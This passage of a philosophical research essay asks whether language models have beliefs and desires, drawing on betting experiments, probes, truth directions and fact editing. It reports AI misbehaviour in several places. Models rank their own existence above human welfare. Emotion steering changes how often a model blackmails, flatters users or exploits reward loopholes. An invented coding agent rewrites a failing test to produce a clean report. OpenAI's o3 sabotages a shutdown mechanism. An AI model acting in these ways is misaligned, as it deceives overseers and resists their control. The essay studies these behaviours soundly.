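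The odds complicate this result. If a model thinks an event is 60% likely and the market price implies 80%, the model should treat the event as overpriced and bet against it, even though it thinks the event will probably happen. A model that always bet on the outcome it thought more likely would look inconsistent here. Pal and colleagues had checked that most of the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin at unfair odds, but that check would not have exposed this habit, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. The models also saw the market price only when they came to bet, and a sensible forecaster might revise its estimate after seeing it. That still would not justify betting on the wrong side, since someone who starts at 60%, sees a price that implies 30% and moves to 40% should still bet on the event.

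Two other experiments by Pal and colleagues do not use odds. In one, models answered trivia questions and could use a perfectly reliable search tool if they were unsure. They tended to search more when their confidence was low, but the link was only moderate, and almost absent for some models. In the other, the experimenters told the model that its answer was wrong. Models were somewhat more likely to stand by answers they were confident in, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best.

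How well a model's confidence matched its accuracy correlated only weakly with whether it acted on that confidence, averaging 0.17 across the experiments. This makes sense on a functional definition, since a belief guides action whether or not it is well founded. The title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) states a consistent result. Commitment to an answer is more relevant than its correctness to whether reported confidence expresses a belief.

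The size of a bet can also indicate confidence. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models predicted whether other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly, and bet an imaginary currency on their predictions. Predictions backed by 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, and those backed by under 1,000 coins about 74%. The coins had no real value, but the size of a bet still depended on something that tracked whether the prediction was correct.

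In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) made the comparison between words and actions more rigorous. They asked what must be true of a system's choices if its stated probabilities are its real credences. Their only assumption about its utilities was that these depend solely on what the system does and how things really are. Without that assumption, utilities could also depend on how each case is described. An agent might then simply want to do whatever it does in each case, so any behaviour would count as rational. That account of the agent is a version of one of Armstrong and Mindermann's three simple descriptions.

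The first of two conditions is that the stated probability should be sufficient, meaning that once we know it, the model's choice provides no further information about who is ill. Suppose that a model gives each of a hundred patients a 20% probability of illness and recommends treatment for some of them, and those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest. The model must have used information that its 20% left out, so the condition fails. The second condition is that as the stated probability of illness rises, choices should shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, some nearly rational agent whose credences are exactly the stated probabilities would make the same choices, and that if either fails, no such agent would. ("Nearly rational" allows for some randomness in choosing.) The result is related to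 Savage's theorem but more modest, and it starts from a system's stated probabilities as well as its choices.

They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of medical diagnosis. The stated probability was not fully sufficient in any of the 16 combinations of model and task, but the gap was often small. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability improved predictions of who was ill by about 5–6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15% for Llama. Choices clearly shifted in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly went wrong in only one, Llama's decisions about feverish children.

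These failures do not show that the models lacked credences. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.23 for one patient and 0.17 for another, but rounds both to 20% when it reports them. If it then treats only the first patient, its choice reveals a difference that its reports left out, so the stated probability is not sufficient even though the model has a credence for each patient. Smolin and Wilder's method allows for this by treating a stated probability as one imperfect measurement of z. When they applied a similar test of sufficiency to z itself, the remaining gap for highly capable models was under 5%. The age of the models probably also explains some of the disagreement with Pal and colleagues, since those in the 2025 experiments are now far behind the best, and Smolin and Wilder found that coherence rises with capability.

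People would not do perfectly on these tests either. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica imagines a speaker whose audience objects to every word she might use for a model's "beliefs". The speaker replies that the beliefs people report also vary with how they are asked, and don't always explain what they decide. If having beliefs required a perfect match between what people say and how they bet, we would have to conclude that most people have none.

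Passing the tests is also limited evidence. Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass while misreporting its beliefs. It would only have to make its choices fit its false reports throughout the experiment.

### Whether a model's probabilities fit together

Besides linking credence to action, the specification requires credences to fit with one another and change sensibly with evidence. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative, so that its probabilities add up to 1.1. Suppose also that it will pay up to its stated probability for a ticket that returns 1 if the outcome happens. It will pay 1.1 for tickets on both outcomes and get back exactly 1, losing 0.1 whatever happens. Ramsey pointed out that incoherent credences expose a person to bets of this kind, which philosophers call Dutch books.

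Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in the forecasts of three models. For example, they checked whether a model rated a film more likely to score at least 95% with reviewers than to reach some lower score. When each question came in a separate conversation, most models broke each kind of probability rule in more than half of the scenarios. When all the questions came in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30.

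This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that models answering separate prompts were still predictable, because the two tests measure different things. A tiny error is enough for a Dutch book, so a model that gave an event 60% in one conversation and its opposite 42% in another would fail, even though an observer could predict its decisions very well. In a single conversation, the model can see its earlier answers and make the next one consistent with them. That shows a grasp of the rules of probability, but the credences may not have been coherent before the model wrote them down.

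Filbry and colleagues also examined how models change their probabilities. In one task, the prompt described an invented world with eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments, and gave all the relevant probabilities. The model had to state how likely each kind was after each result. None of the five models in this part of the study could do this without reasoning first. The three that had a reasoning mode came very close to the exact answer when they used it. In a harder version that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro without a programming tool sometimes reported the results of simulations it had never run. With the tool, it wrote a suitable program and did as well as an ideal reasoner.

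A student who works through such a problem in an exam need not believe anything about proteins. Filbry and colleagues' other task is closer to the conditionalisation clause, because it used the models' own judgements. The model tried to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The experimenters asked it how likely each answer would be for each candidate, calculated what its probabilities should then be, and compared these with the probabilities it reported. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions when it could reason, but all the models soon became inconsistent when they could not. So a language model's written reasoning seems to play part of the role that the specification gives to inference.

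Models sometimes perform better when they depart from conditionalisation. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for models to take evidence into account. Some came close to exact conditionalisation, while others relied on a learned rule of thumb, which often led to better performance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' explicit probabilities describe the world badly, so correct calculations with them carry the errors forward. An observer might therefore do better to infer a model's credences from its behaviour than to compute them from the probabilities it states. There is also some evidence that coherence improves with scale. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* compares models from five families that have had only pre-training, and the larger and more capable ones follow the theorem more closely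 when they update.

Consistent answers do not always come from a stable belief. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) reverses the guessing game, so that the model secretly picks something and the user asks the questions. If the model has said that its animal is a mammal and can swim, it could have had a dolphin in mind throughout, or it could have drifted from a dolphin to an otter without contradicting itself. The paper calls such a drift implicit inconsistency, and a user who reads only the answers could not detect it.

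### Measuring what a model wants

Most of this research takes the model's goal from the prompt and investigates its beliefs. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) investigated preferences not stated in the prompt. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because models may favour whichever option comes first, they asked each question in both orders and combined the results.

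They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some wavering. The model should prefer x to y with probability

Pr(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better this formula fits a model's choices, the more the choices look as if they come from a single scale of value.

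The fit improved as models grew. Larger models were more decisive, and their answers varied less when the wording of a comparison changed. They also rarely preferred x to y, y to z and z to x; for the largest models, the chance that a random trio of outcomes formed such a cycle was under 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense". Some of the values were disturbing, and in some cases models ranked their own existence above human well-being.

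The finding about circular choices is weaker evidence of desire than it seems. A program that always chose the option with more letters would never choose in circles, it would prefer one of almost any two options, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly, but it wouldn't want anything. Any system that scores each option and picks the higher one will behave this way, whatever the score measures. So the experiment provides good evidence that large models compare very different outcomes on something like a common scale, but much less evidence that a place on that scale is a desire. Completeness and transitivity also justify only a ranking. To say that a model values one outcome twice as much as another, we need either the formula's assumption about wavering or choices between gambles.

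Another objection is that the answers may be unstable. A model that always replied "A" would pick each outcome half the time once the results from both orders of the options were averaged, so it would look indifferent between any two outcomes. Averaging therefore hides some instability. But it could not turn a habit of saying "A" into a consistent ranking of 500 outcomes, so the habit cannot explain the main result. The forced choice is more worrying, because someone who must answer "A" or "B" to every question will produce a ranking even of things she has never cared about. We would learn more if the test also allowed her to say that she didn't mind.

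We can instead test whether a preference shows up when nobody has asked about preferences. Marks and colleagues did this when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a coin toss into a user's message. Similarly, Mazeika and colleagues report that when they trained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, the change carried over to situations that the training had not included. We would not expect a habit tied to particular sentences to spread this way.

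The role of desire in Doyle's means clause suggests a stricter test. If a model wants p, telling it that M leads to p should make it more inclined to do M, and telling it that M prevents p should make it less inclined. It should also be willing to give something up for p, but less willing the more it must give up. The letter-counting program would fail this test because it prefers one sentence to another but does nothing to bring about what either describes.

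Language models have had difficulty adjusting their behaviour to the penalty for a wrong answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) examines what models do when they lose points for wrong answers and are free to abstain. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. Answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 90% confident, since p − 9(1 − p) is positive only when p is above 0.9. The models' stated confidence was informative enough that they could have used a simple rule based on it to decide when to abstain. But they kept answering when the penalties were high, and lost many points.

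Smolin and Wilder's strongest model did adjust to the penalties in its instructions, but a model's failure to do so has at least two explanations. The model may not want to avoid a penalty that exists only in a prompt. Or it may want to avoid the penalty but have a stronger habit of answering, left over from training that rewarded answers. The same two explanations are possible for a person who keeps smoking after the price of cigarettes doubles, but we can ask the person about cravings and failed attempts to stop, and we have some idea how much to trust the replies.

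## Testing the specification against what is inside

A model's answers may not show why it ignores a penalty, but the activity inside the network might. Examining that activity helps only if the network has inner states that can play the roles of particular beliefs and desires. In 1990 three philosophers argued that networks of a certain kind have no such states.

### Sixteen sentences in 68 connections

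Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, start from what everyday psychology assumes about beliefs. A belief has a content, it can cause other beliefs and actions, and people can gain or lose it separately. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. We can also ask which belief or desire caused a particular action. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she could do both at the office, but she may have gone there today only because she wanted to talk to the assistant.

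They then trained a small network to classify 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have fleas", as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two new sentences, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

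A network of this shape has only 68 connections, and all the sentences share them. No unit or weight belongs to "Dogs have fur" in particular. When Ramsey and his co-authors trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and they could not point to any of these differences as the added belief. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out their argument in steps, roughly as follows:

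1. The network has no separate part that represents any one proposition.
2. So the representation of a particular proposition does not cause anything in the network.
3. Everyday psychology implies that particular beliefs do cause particular thoughts and actions.
4. So if the best models of human thought are networks of this kind, everyday psychology is false.

Ramsey and colleagues defended only this conditional and thought it too early to say whether human minds work that way. We can apply their argument to artificial networks without waiting for psychology to settle that question. If a language model stores what it has learned the way their network did, the argument implies that it has no beliefs in the everyday sense, however good its answers are.

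### Spread out but separable

Egan objects that step 2 does not follow from step 1, because a state can be spread over many parts and still be a cause. Geneticists say that a certain gene causes sickle cell anaemia, although the complex of chemicals that makes up the gene may not count as a unit in biochemistry. She also cites a simple network, described by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is distributed.

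Ramsey and his co-authors had considered something similar. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the addresses could erase that sentence without changing the others. They conceded that a network might contain a hidden encoding like this and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. But they thought it was up to their critics to show that one was likely.

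They were more dismissive of the idea that a belief is a pattern of activity. In their network, the pattern for "Dogs have fur" exists only while that sentence is the input, but people still believe that kangaroos are marsupials when they are thinking about something else. A lasting disposition to produce the pattern would avoid this problem, but they could not see what it would mean for one such disposition to be active while another was inactive.

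This last objection is much weaker against a language model. A network with only four hidden units has little room for separate patterns. A language model has thousands of numbers for each token, and a list that long can be the sum of many patterns, each present or absent. Researchers call such a pattern a direction, because we can treat the numbers as coordinates and measure how far the activity lies along a line. If one stored fact shows up in the activity on some occasion and another does not, we can say which played a role, as we can with Alice's two desires.

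A modern network would therefore have something like separate beliefs if researchers could find a pattern that goes with one proposition in many different texts, and if altering that pattern changed the answers that depend on the proposition while leaving most other answers unchanged. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025) argues that language models can meet a related standard, the philosopher Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge. Roughly, Davies requires a single inner state to be the common cause of many related performances. This requirement is close to the condition that excluded Block's lookup table.

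### Reading an Othello board

The best-known search for such patterns used the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. In 2023 Kenneth Li and his co-authors trained a language model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The model learned to produce mostly legal moves, although there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them. Goldstein and Levinstein use the case to explain how probing works:

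1. The researchers run the network on many games and record its activations.
2. They label each recording with what is really on each of the 64 squares at that point: a black disc, a white disc or nothing.
3. They train a probe, which is a separate and much smaller classifier, to predict the contents of a square from the activations alone.
4. They check how often the probe is right.

The Othello probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the activations contained the state of the board. To test whether the network used it, the researchers altered the activations so that a probe would read, for example, a white disc on E4 instead of a black one, and then let the network continue. A player has to trap opposing discs with each move, so changing one disc can change which moves are legal. The network's moves now suited the altered board, even though it had read the same list of moves as before.

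Chalmers thinks that adding the intervention strengthens the case that the network has an attitude whose content is the state of the board. The evidence for that content is strong, because the network's internal state depends on the moves and affects play in the right way. The evidence that the attitude is belief is weaker. The network uses the state of the board only to choose a move, much as a thermostat uses the temperature only to switch the heating, and it has no suppositions or wishes about the board to contrast with beliefs.

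The result also depends on which concepts the researchers look for. Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probes give very different results if they classify the squares relative to the player whose turn it is instead of by colour. A probe may therefore fail because it was trained to detect a concept the network does not use.

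Finding concepts is not enough to find propositions. If a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Ana lives in Peru, a probe that detects all four names does not reveal who lives where. Chalmers describes a method from Feng and colleagues (2024) that addresses this with three probes. One detects people, another detects countries, and the third identifies which of them belong together, using a part of the activity where linked items have the same values. The method then combines the results into propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". So far it works only for a few kinds of statement that the researchers chose in advance.

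### Four conditions on a belief-like state

To count as a belief, an inner state has to do more than carry information. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four further conditions, each of which a state can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state mostly marks truths as true on subjects where the model ought to know | "True and easy to check online" would fit the same examples |
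| Coherence | Its verdicts obey logic and probability, and survive rewording | The sentences that most Westerners believe might be about as consistent |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works across subjects | A feature unrelated to truth could be just as uniform |
| Use | The model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, in producing its output | Many states affect the output without being beliefs |

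Accuracy corresponds roughly to the input clauses of a functional specification, coherence to the inference clauses, and use to the output clauses. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though people have false beliefs, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model does well. They apply the condition only to settled matters. They admit that someone who controlled all of a model's training data could give it terrible beliefs that were perfectly reasonable on its evidence, but they prefer to test for truth because reasonableness is much harder to check.

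Nothing in the specification corresponds to uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, since researchers could hardly interpret a network that represented truth differently for every subject. A network that fails this requirement may still have beliefs, but they will be harder to find.

Use is the hardest criterion to test. If researchers edit a network's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". The effect of changing a belief is much harder to predict, because it depends on the model's goal. For example, better information makes an honest assistant more helpful but a deceptive one more dangerous. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing cases where the goal is explicit, such as when someone leaving the house in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers edit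 the model's representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence the representation works as a belief.

### The search for an inner marker of truth

Researchers have mostly looked for a single pattern that marks sentences as true. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true from false sentences with high accuracy. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann negated a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. A method by Collin Burns and colleagues, which looked for coherence instead of accuracy, was also fragile.

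Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then found directions in models' internal activity that separated true from false statements across several sets of sentences, including some with negations. Moving the activity along such a direction changed whether a model called a statement true. In 2024 Bürger and colleagues proposed that the earlier failures arose because there are two directions. One tracks whether the sentence is true. The other matches the truth for sentences without "not" and is reversed for sentences with it. For sentences about cities, this second direction in effect tracks whether the city is in the named country.

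A probe trained only on sentences without "not" cannot distinguish the two directions, because they always agree on those sentences, so it will pick up a mixture of both. The next table gives each direction a value of +1 or −1 and shows what such a probe would read if it weighted one twice as heavily as the other.

| Sentence | True? | City and country match? | Reading if matching counts double | Reading if truth counts double |
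|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +3 | +3 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The probe is right about all four sentences if truth counts double, but wrong about the last two if matching counts double.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer and found that both things happen within one network (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*). In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on simple sentences about cities was nearly perfect from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 it got negated sentences almost exactly backwards. At layer 7, the matching direction was much stronger than the truth direction. The two were about equally strong at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and by the middle layers the truth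 direction was stronger. The pair of directions thus seems to belong to a stage in the computation when the network has looked up the fact but has not finished applying the "not".

Later training can also affect this step. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, before and after training on examples of good answers. Before this training, a probe trained on simple statements reversed true and false on negated ones, and the models answered "False" to almost everything. Afterwards, the same kind of probe classified the negated statements correctly, and the models' answers improved. But probes trained on negated statements did extremely well even before this training. The models therefore contained the information before their answers reflected it, so a probe's success does not show that a model uses the information.

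Negation seems to have its own direction. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) derived one from English sentences in each of three small models. Adding or subtracting this direction inserted or removed negation in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian sentences at least 85% of the time. This is a good sign for coherence, since a network that represents "not" separately from particular words could apply it to any fact.

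*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether truth probes respond only to wording by comparing Marks and Tegmark's probes with classifiers that saw only the words. Those classifiers did little better than chance on most of the sets, so the probes had found something more than wording. But the probes sometimes transferred poorly between sets. When they were trained on statements that one number was larger than another and tested on statements that one was smaller, their published accuracies were only 7% and 55%.

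Truth is harder to detect inside a network when the network has to compute the answer instead of recalling it. Poulis and his co-authors tested sums with up to three operations, and statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. On these tasks, the probes succeeded only in later layers and transferred less well. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the direction that distinguished true statements from false ones, and sometimes made the probes transfer better between factual tasks.

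*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives the most encouraging evidence for uniformity. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but on only some of the existing tests of honesty. Probes trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so some directions in the model cover a wide range of cases. However, chat training moves the representation of sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, further from those of other kinds of falsehood, so a lie detector trained on plain facts may miss sycophantic lies in the very models people use.

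By late 2026, some open models clearly had an internal marker of truth for simple facts, and this marker handles negation after the first several layers. It is less reliable when the model has to count or calculate, and there is still limited evidence that models use it as people use beliefs. These probes were run on fairly small models, and the failures may not carry over to the best models.

### Editing a single fact

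Henry can forget where the keys are and remember everything else. Researchers have tried to produce such changes in language models. In 2022 Meng and colleagues looked for where GPT-J stored the location of the Eiffel Tower. They scrambled the activity for the words "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Then they restored the original activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought "Paris" back. Some activity in a middle layer was especially important. When they adjusted that layer to favour "Rome", the model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

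This looks like a belief combining with other beliefs, but other researchers soon found cases where that failed. Asked to complete "Rome has a tower called", a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome did not mention it. Edits also seemed to depend on words more than concepts, since the model handled "cheese" and "fromage" separately. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) had already proposed checking whether changing one belief changes the beliefs that follow from it, and whether it wrongly changes unrelated ones.

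These failures are clearer evidence that the edit was flawed than that the model lacked the belief. If the model stores the fact in several places and the researchers change only one, the result will be inconsistent even if the original state played the role of a belief perfectly.

Language models can also acquire a single belief without changing their weights. One objection to the 1990 network was that people can learn where the keys are just by being told, whereas the network would need retraining. A travel chatbot that reads that a flight leaves at nine can immediately use this in planning, without changing anything else it has learned. In this respect, a fact in the context window is more like Henry's belief about the keys than a fact edited into the weights is.

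### Goals, intentions and emotions

To train a probe for truth, researchers need sentences they know to be true or false, but they have no similar list of what a model wants. Chalmers notes that probing therefore does not obviously extend to goals, and there is much less evidence about inner desires than about inner beliefs.

The nearest thing to an inner goal may be a function vector. Shown "hot, cold; tall, short; big", a language model will usually continue with "small". Researchers identify the attention mechanisms that matter most for the task, average their outputs over many examples, and add the averages together. The resulting vector can make a model perform the task. Friedman and Duede discuss an assessment by Williams, who asks whether function vectors, and features like the one for "rabbit" that became active before Claude wrote its rhyme, are intentions. Williams looks for these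 marks of intention:

- it has the function of bringing about what it represents;
- it can concern something some way off;
- its content can be abstract enough to allow more than one way of fulfilling it;
- it involves commitment, so that it resists reconsideration and fits with other intentions;
- it plays a part in wider planning.

The two kinds of state do fairly well on the first three. For example, they can concern a word at least ten tokens ahead. Commitment is more doubtful. A model that seemed to have settled on ending a line with "hat" often wrote words that would also have suited "cat", so the rejected option still had some influence. Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they are not intentions in our sense. Friedman and Duede make the fair point that people also choose plans that leave a good alternative open.

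A bigger gap is that neither kind of state has passed the test that Doyle's means clause suggests. A vector that makes a model produce opposites is more like a skill than a desire. It would be closer to a desire if the model did whatever it had reason to think would lead to opposites, such as looking them up. Cappelen and Dever rely on a broader list of the marks of desire. One mark is that information bearing on what someone wants tends to capture their attention, and researchers might be able to observe something like this inside a network.

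Research on emotions gives better evidence that inner states change behavior. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) discusses experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found representations of emotion concepts that worked in many contexts. Related emotions had similar representations. Altering these representations changed the model's preferences and how often it used blackmail, told users what they wanted to hear, or exploited a loophole in a task to gain reward.

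Zare applies Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and finds strong evidence only for a weak form of use. Coherence has partial support, uniformity across subjects remains unproven, and accuracy has no direct counterpart for emotions, since a fear can be out of place but not false. Something can change behavior without playing the role of an emotion, just as alcohol changes what people do without being a desire. To show that a state plays the role of fear, researchers would have to find that threats produce it and that it directs attention to the threat and makes avoidance more likely.

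The model's representations for the current speaker also overlap with those it uses for characters in stories, so the emotions may belong to the Assistant as a character. A functionalist can still treat these emotions, like the Assistant's desires, as states of the running system.

### Attitudes in plain text

Some systems store their beliefs and goals as readable text, as the characters in the simulated town of Smallville do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that the language model scores each memory in a character's file for importance and selects the relevant ones. It draws more general conclusions from these, adds them to the file, and then writes a plan for the day, which can change as things happen. Researchers can test whether an entry acts as a belief by editing it and watching what the character does, which is far easier than altering activations.

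Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose building agents around such records in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*. Each stored belief would be linked to its evidence and source, and a "Cognitive Firewall" would limit or reject changes with weak support. An investigator could then ask what changed an agent's belief and whether the change should spread to other agents. The researchers use "belief" as an engineering term and do not claim that agents have beliefs as people do. Such a record would show what the agent had stored, but the output of the network reading it could still be unaffected by an entry or depend on something that was never recorded.

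Written reasoning raises the same problem. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's written reasoning could be plausible yet leave out what had influenced its answer. In one experiment, they rearranged the example questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". Models became more likely to choose "(A)" for a new question, but their written reasoning justified the choice on other grounds.

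However, the experiments on credence suggest that a model's reasoning can lead to an answer without fully explaining it. To test whether a particular step expresses a belief that guides the model, we can change the step and let the model continue. Suppose the model writes that a shop closes at five and plans a trip there for four. If we change the closing time to three, the model should plan an earlier trip. If it still plans the trip for four, the sentence about closing time was not guiding the plan.

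### A running log of attitudes

Chalmers proposes combining such methods in what he calls thought logging. A logging system would take in the computational facts about an AI system, and perhaps facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of its attitudes. In his chess example, the log records that the system has the goal of winning, judges with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it.

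A complete log of attitudes may be impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, and so has infinitely many beliefs. Chalmers suggests recording only the active or most important attitudes, or answering queries about particular propositions. A fuller log would also link each attitude to the earlier attitudes that led to it and to the mechanism responsible. Those links matter most to a functionalist, because without them the log would not show that the states were related as the clauses require.

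No present method comes close to producing such a log. Probes detect only what researchers have thought to ask about. Sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic used to find millions of features in one of its models, are more open-ended. One of them re-described the activity at each token using about 100 active features out of 34 million. Claude itself judged what the features meant, and just under half seemed interpretable. But a list of active features would mostly contain concepts, without the propositions and attitudes that the log is meant to record.

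### Belief or mere acceptance

Even if a probe identifies the right proposition, the system's attitude to it might not be belief. Friedman and Duede cite the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while preparing his defence, but seriously doubt it at home. Acceptances guide action, can concern any subject and have to be fairly consistent, so a state that satisfied Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions might be only an acceptance. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are far too coarse to distinguish acceptance from belief. They recommend observing behaviour in many contexts, with different practical stakes and evidence.

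They are right that a probe trained on true and false sentences cannot settle this. But the way they distinguish the two attitudes also suggests how to improve the probing experiments. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, whereas acceptances vary with the purpose at hand. Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan an evacuation on the assumption that the town's bridge is down. Researchers could follow the inner marker for "the bridge is down" while changing one thing at a time:

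| Change | If the marker tracks belief | If the marker tracks acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads a reliable report that the bridge has collapsed | It should rise | It may already be high because of the assumption |
| The planning ends and a driver asks for the quickest route | It should stay about the same | It should fall |

Schouten and colleagues found in 2025 that adding a premise before a sentence can change a truth probe's output for that sentence. If a premise the model is only asked to assume has as much effect as a credible report, the probe is measuring something closer to acceptance. If only the report has much effect, the probe is measuring something closer to belief.

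Activations might also help distinguish belief from assumption when behaviour does not. If the user never changes the subject, an assistant that assumes throughout the conversation that the bridge is down will make the same plan as one that believes it.

Friedman and Duede's stronger point is that researchers need to know what a system does in its normal surroundings before they know what to look for inside. They cite research on fish that locate objects with weak electric fields. Scientists had first tested the fish with signals that covered the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that prey produces much more local signals, and tests with these signals revealed a filtering mechanism they had missed. Most of the truth probes described above use isolated sentences about cities and sums, which give a model little reason to accept anything it does not believe. An agent halfway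 through a long task has many such reasons, because it is working from a user's assumptions towards a goal.

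## Explaining what learned systems do by what they believe and want

Two quite different sets of beliefs and desires may explain the same action by an agent on a long task. In an invented example, an online shop asks a coding agent to prepare a program for release and finish with a report showing that every test passes. (A test feeds the program an input and compares the result with the right answer.) One test places an order of exactly £50 and expects free delivery. The program charges £4 for delivery, so the test fails. The agent leaves the program unchanged and rewrites the test to expect the £4 charge. The report now shows no failures.

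The agent may want a clean report and believe that rewriting the test is the easiest way to get one. Or it may want the program to work and believe the test is wrong, because it thinks free delivery starts above £50. Doyle's means clause covers both cases, and either explanation makes the edit reasonable. But the shop's owner would want to know which is true, since the first agent will cover up other faults and the second has only misunderstood a rule.

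### Changing one thing at a time

An experimenter can separate the two explanations by first changing only what the agent is told, then changing only its task.

| What the experimenter does | If the agent wants a clean report | If it wants working code and thinks the test is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | It rewrites the test | It rewrites the test |
| Adds that a colleague has checked the test against the shop's rules and found it correct | It still rewrites the test, if that is easier than repairing the program | It repairs the program and leaves the test alone |
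| Gives the original information but asks for no report | It has no reason to touch the test | It still rewrites the test |

Suppose a rewrite after the colleague's message is 80% likely under the first explanation and 10% likely under the second. An observer who thought the two explanations equally probable, then saw the agent rewrite the test despite the message, should give the first a probability of (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.89. The original rewrite should not have changed the observer's probabilities, because it was equally likely under both explanations.

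The message may change more than the agent's belief about the test. An agent that wants a clean report might infer that someone will inspect the test file, and repair the program to avoid detection. The experimenter can check for this by adding that nobody will open the file again. Another agent might treat the message as an order to leave the test alone, and obey while still thinking the test is wrong. To check for this, the experimenter can have the same message come from a colleague whose previous checks were all mistaken. An agent weighing evidence would trust the message less, but one following an order would probably obey it anyway.

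The agent may also have no such belief or desire. Training might have left it with habits of editing whichever line an error message points to and stopping when it reads the word "checked". In that case, a copy of the shop's rules that promised free delivery on orders of "£50 or more" would have no effect, although it implies that the test is right. An agent with a belief about the test should respond to the rules as well as to the colleague's message, but not to news that the colleague has checked some other test.

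### Models that avoided being switched off

Researchers used this method in a dispute that began in 2025. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when instructed to allow a shutdown.

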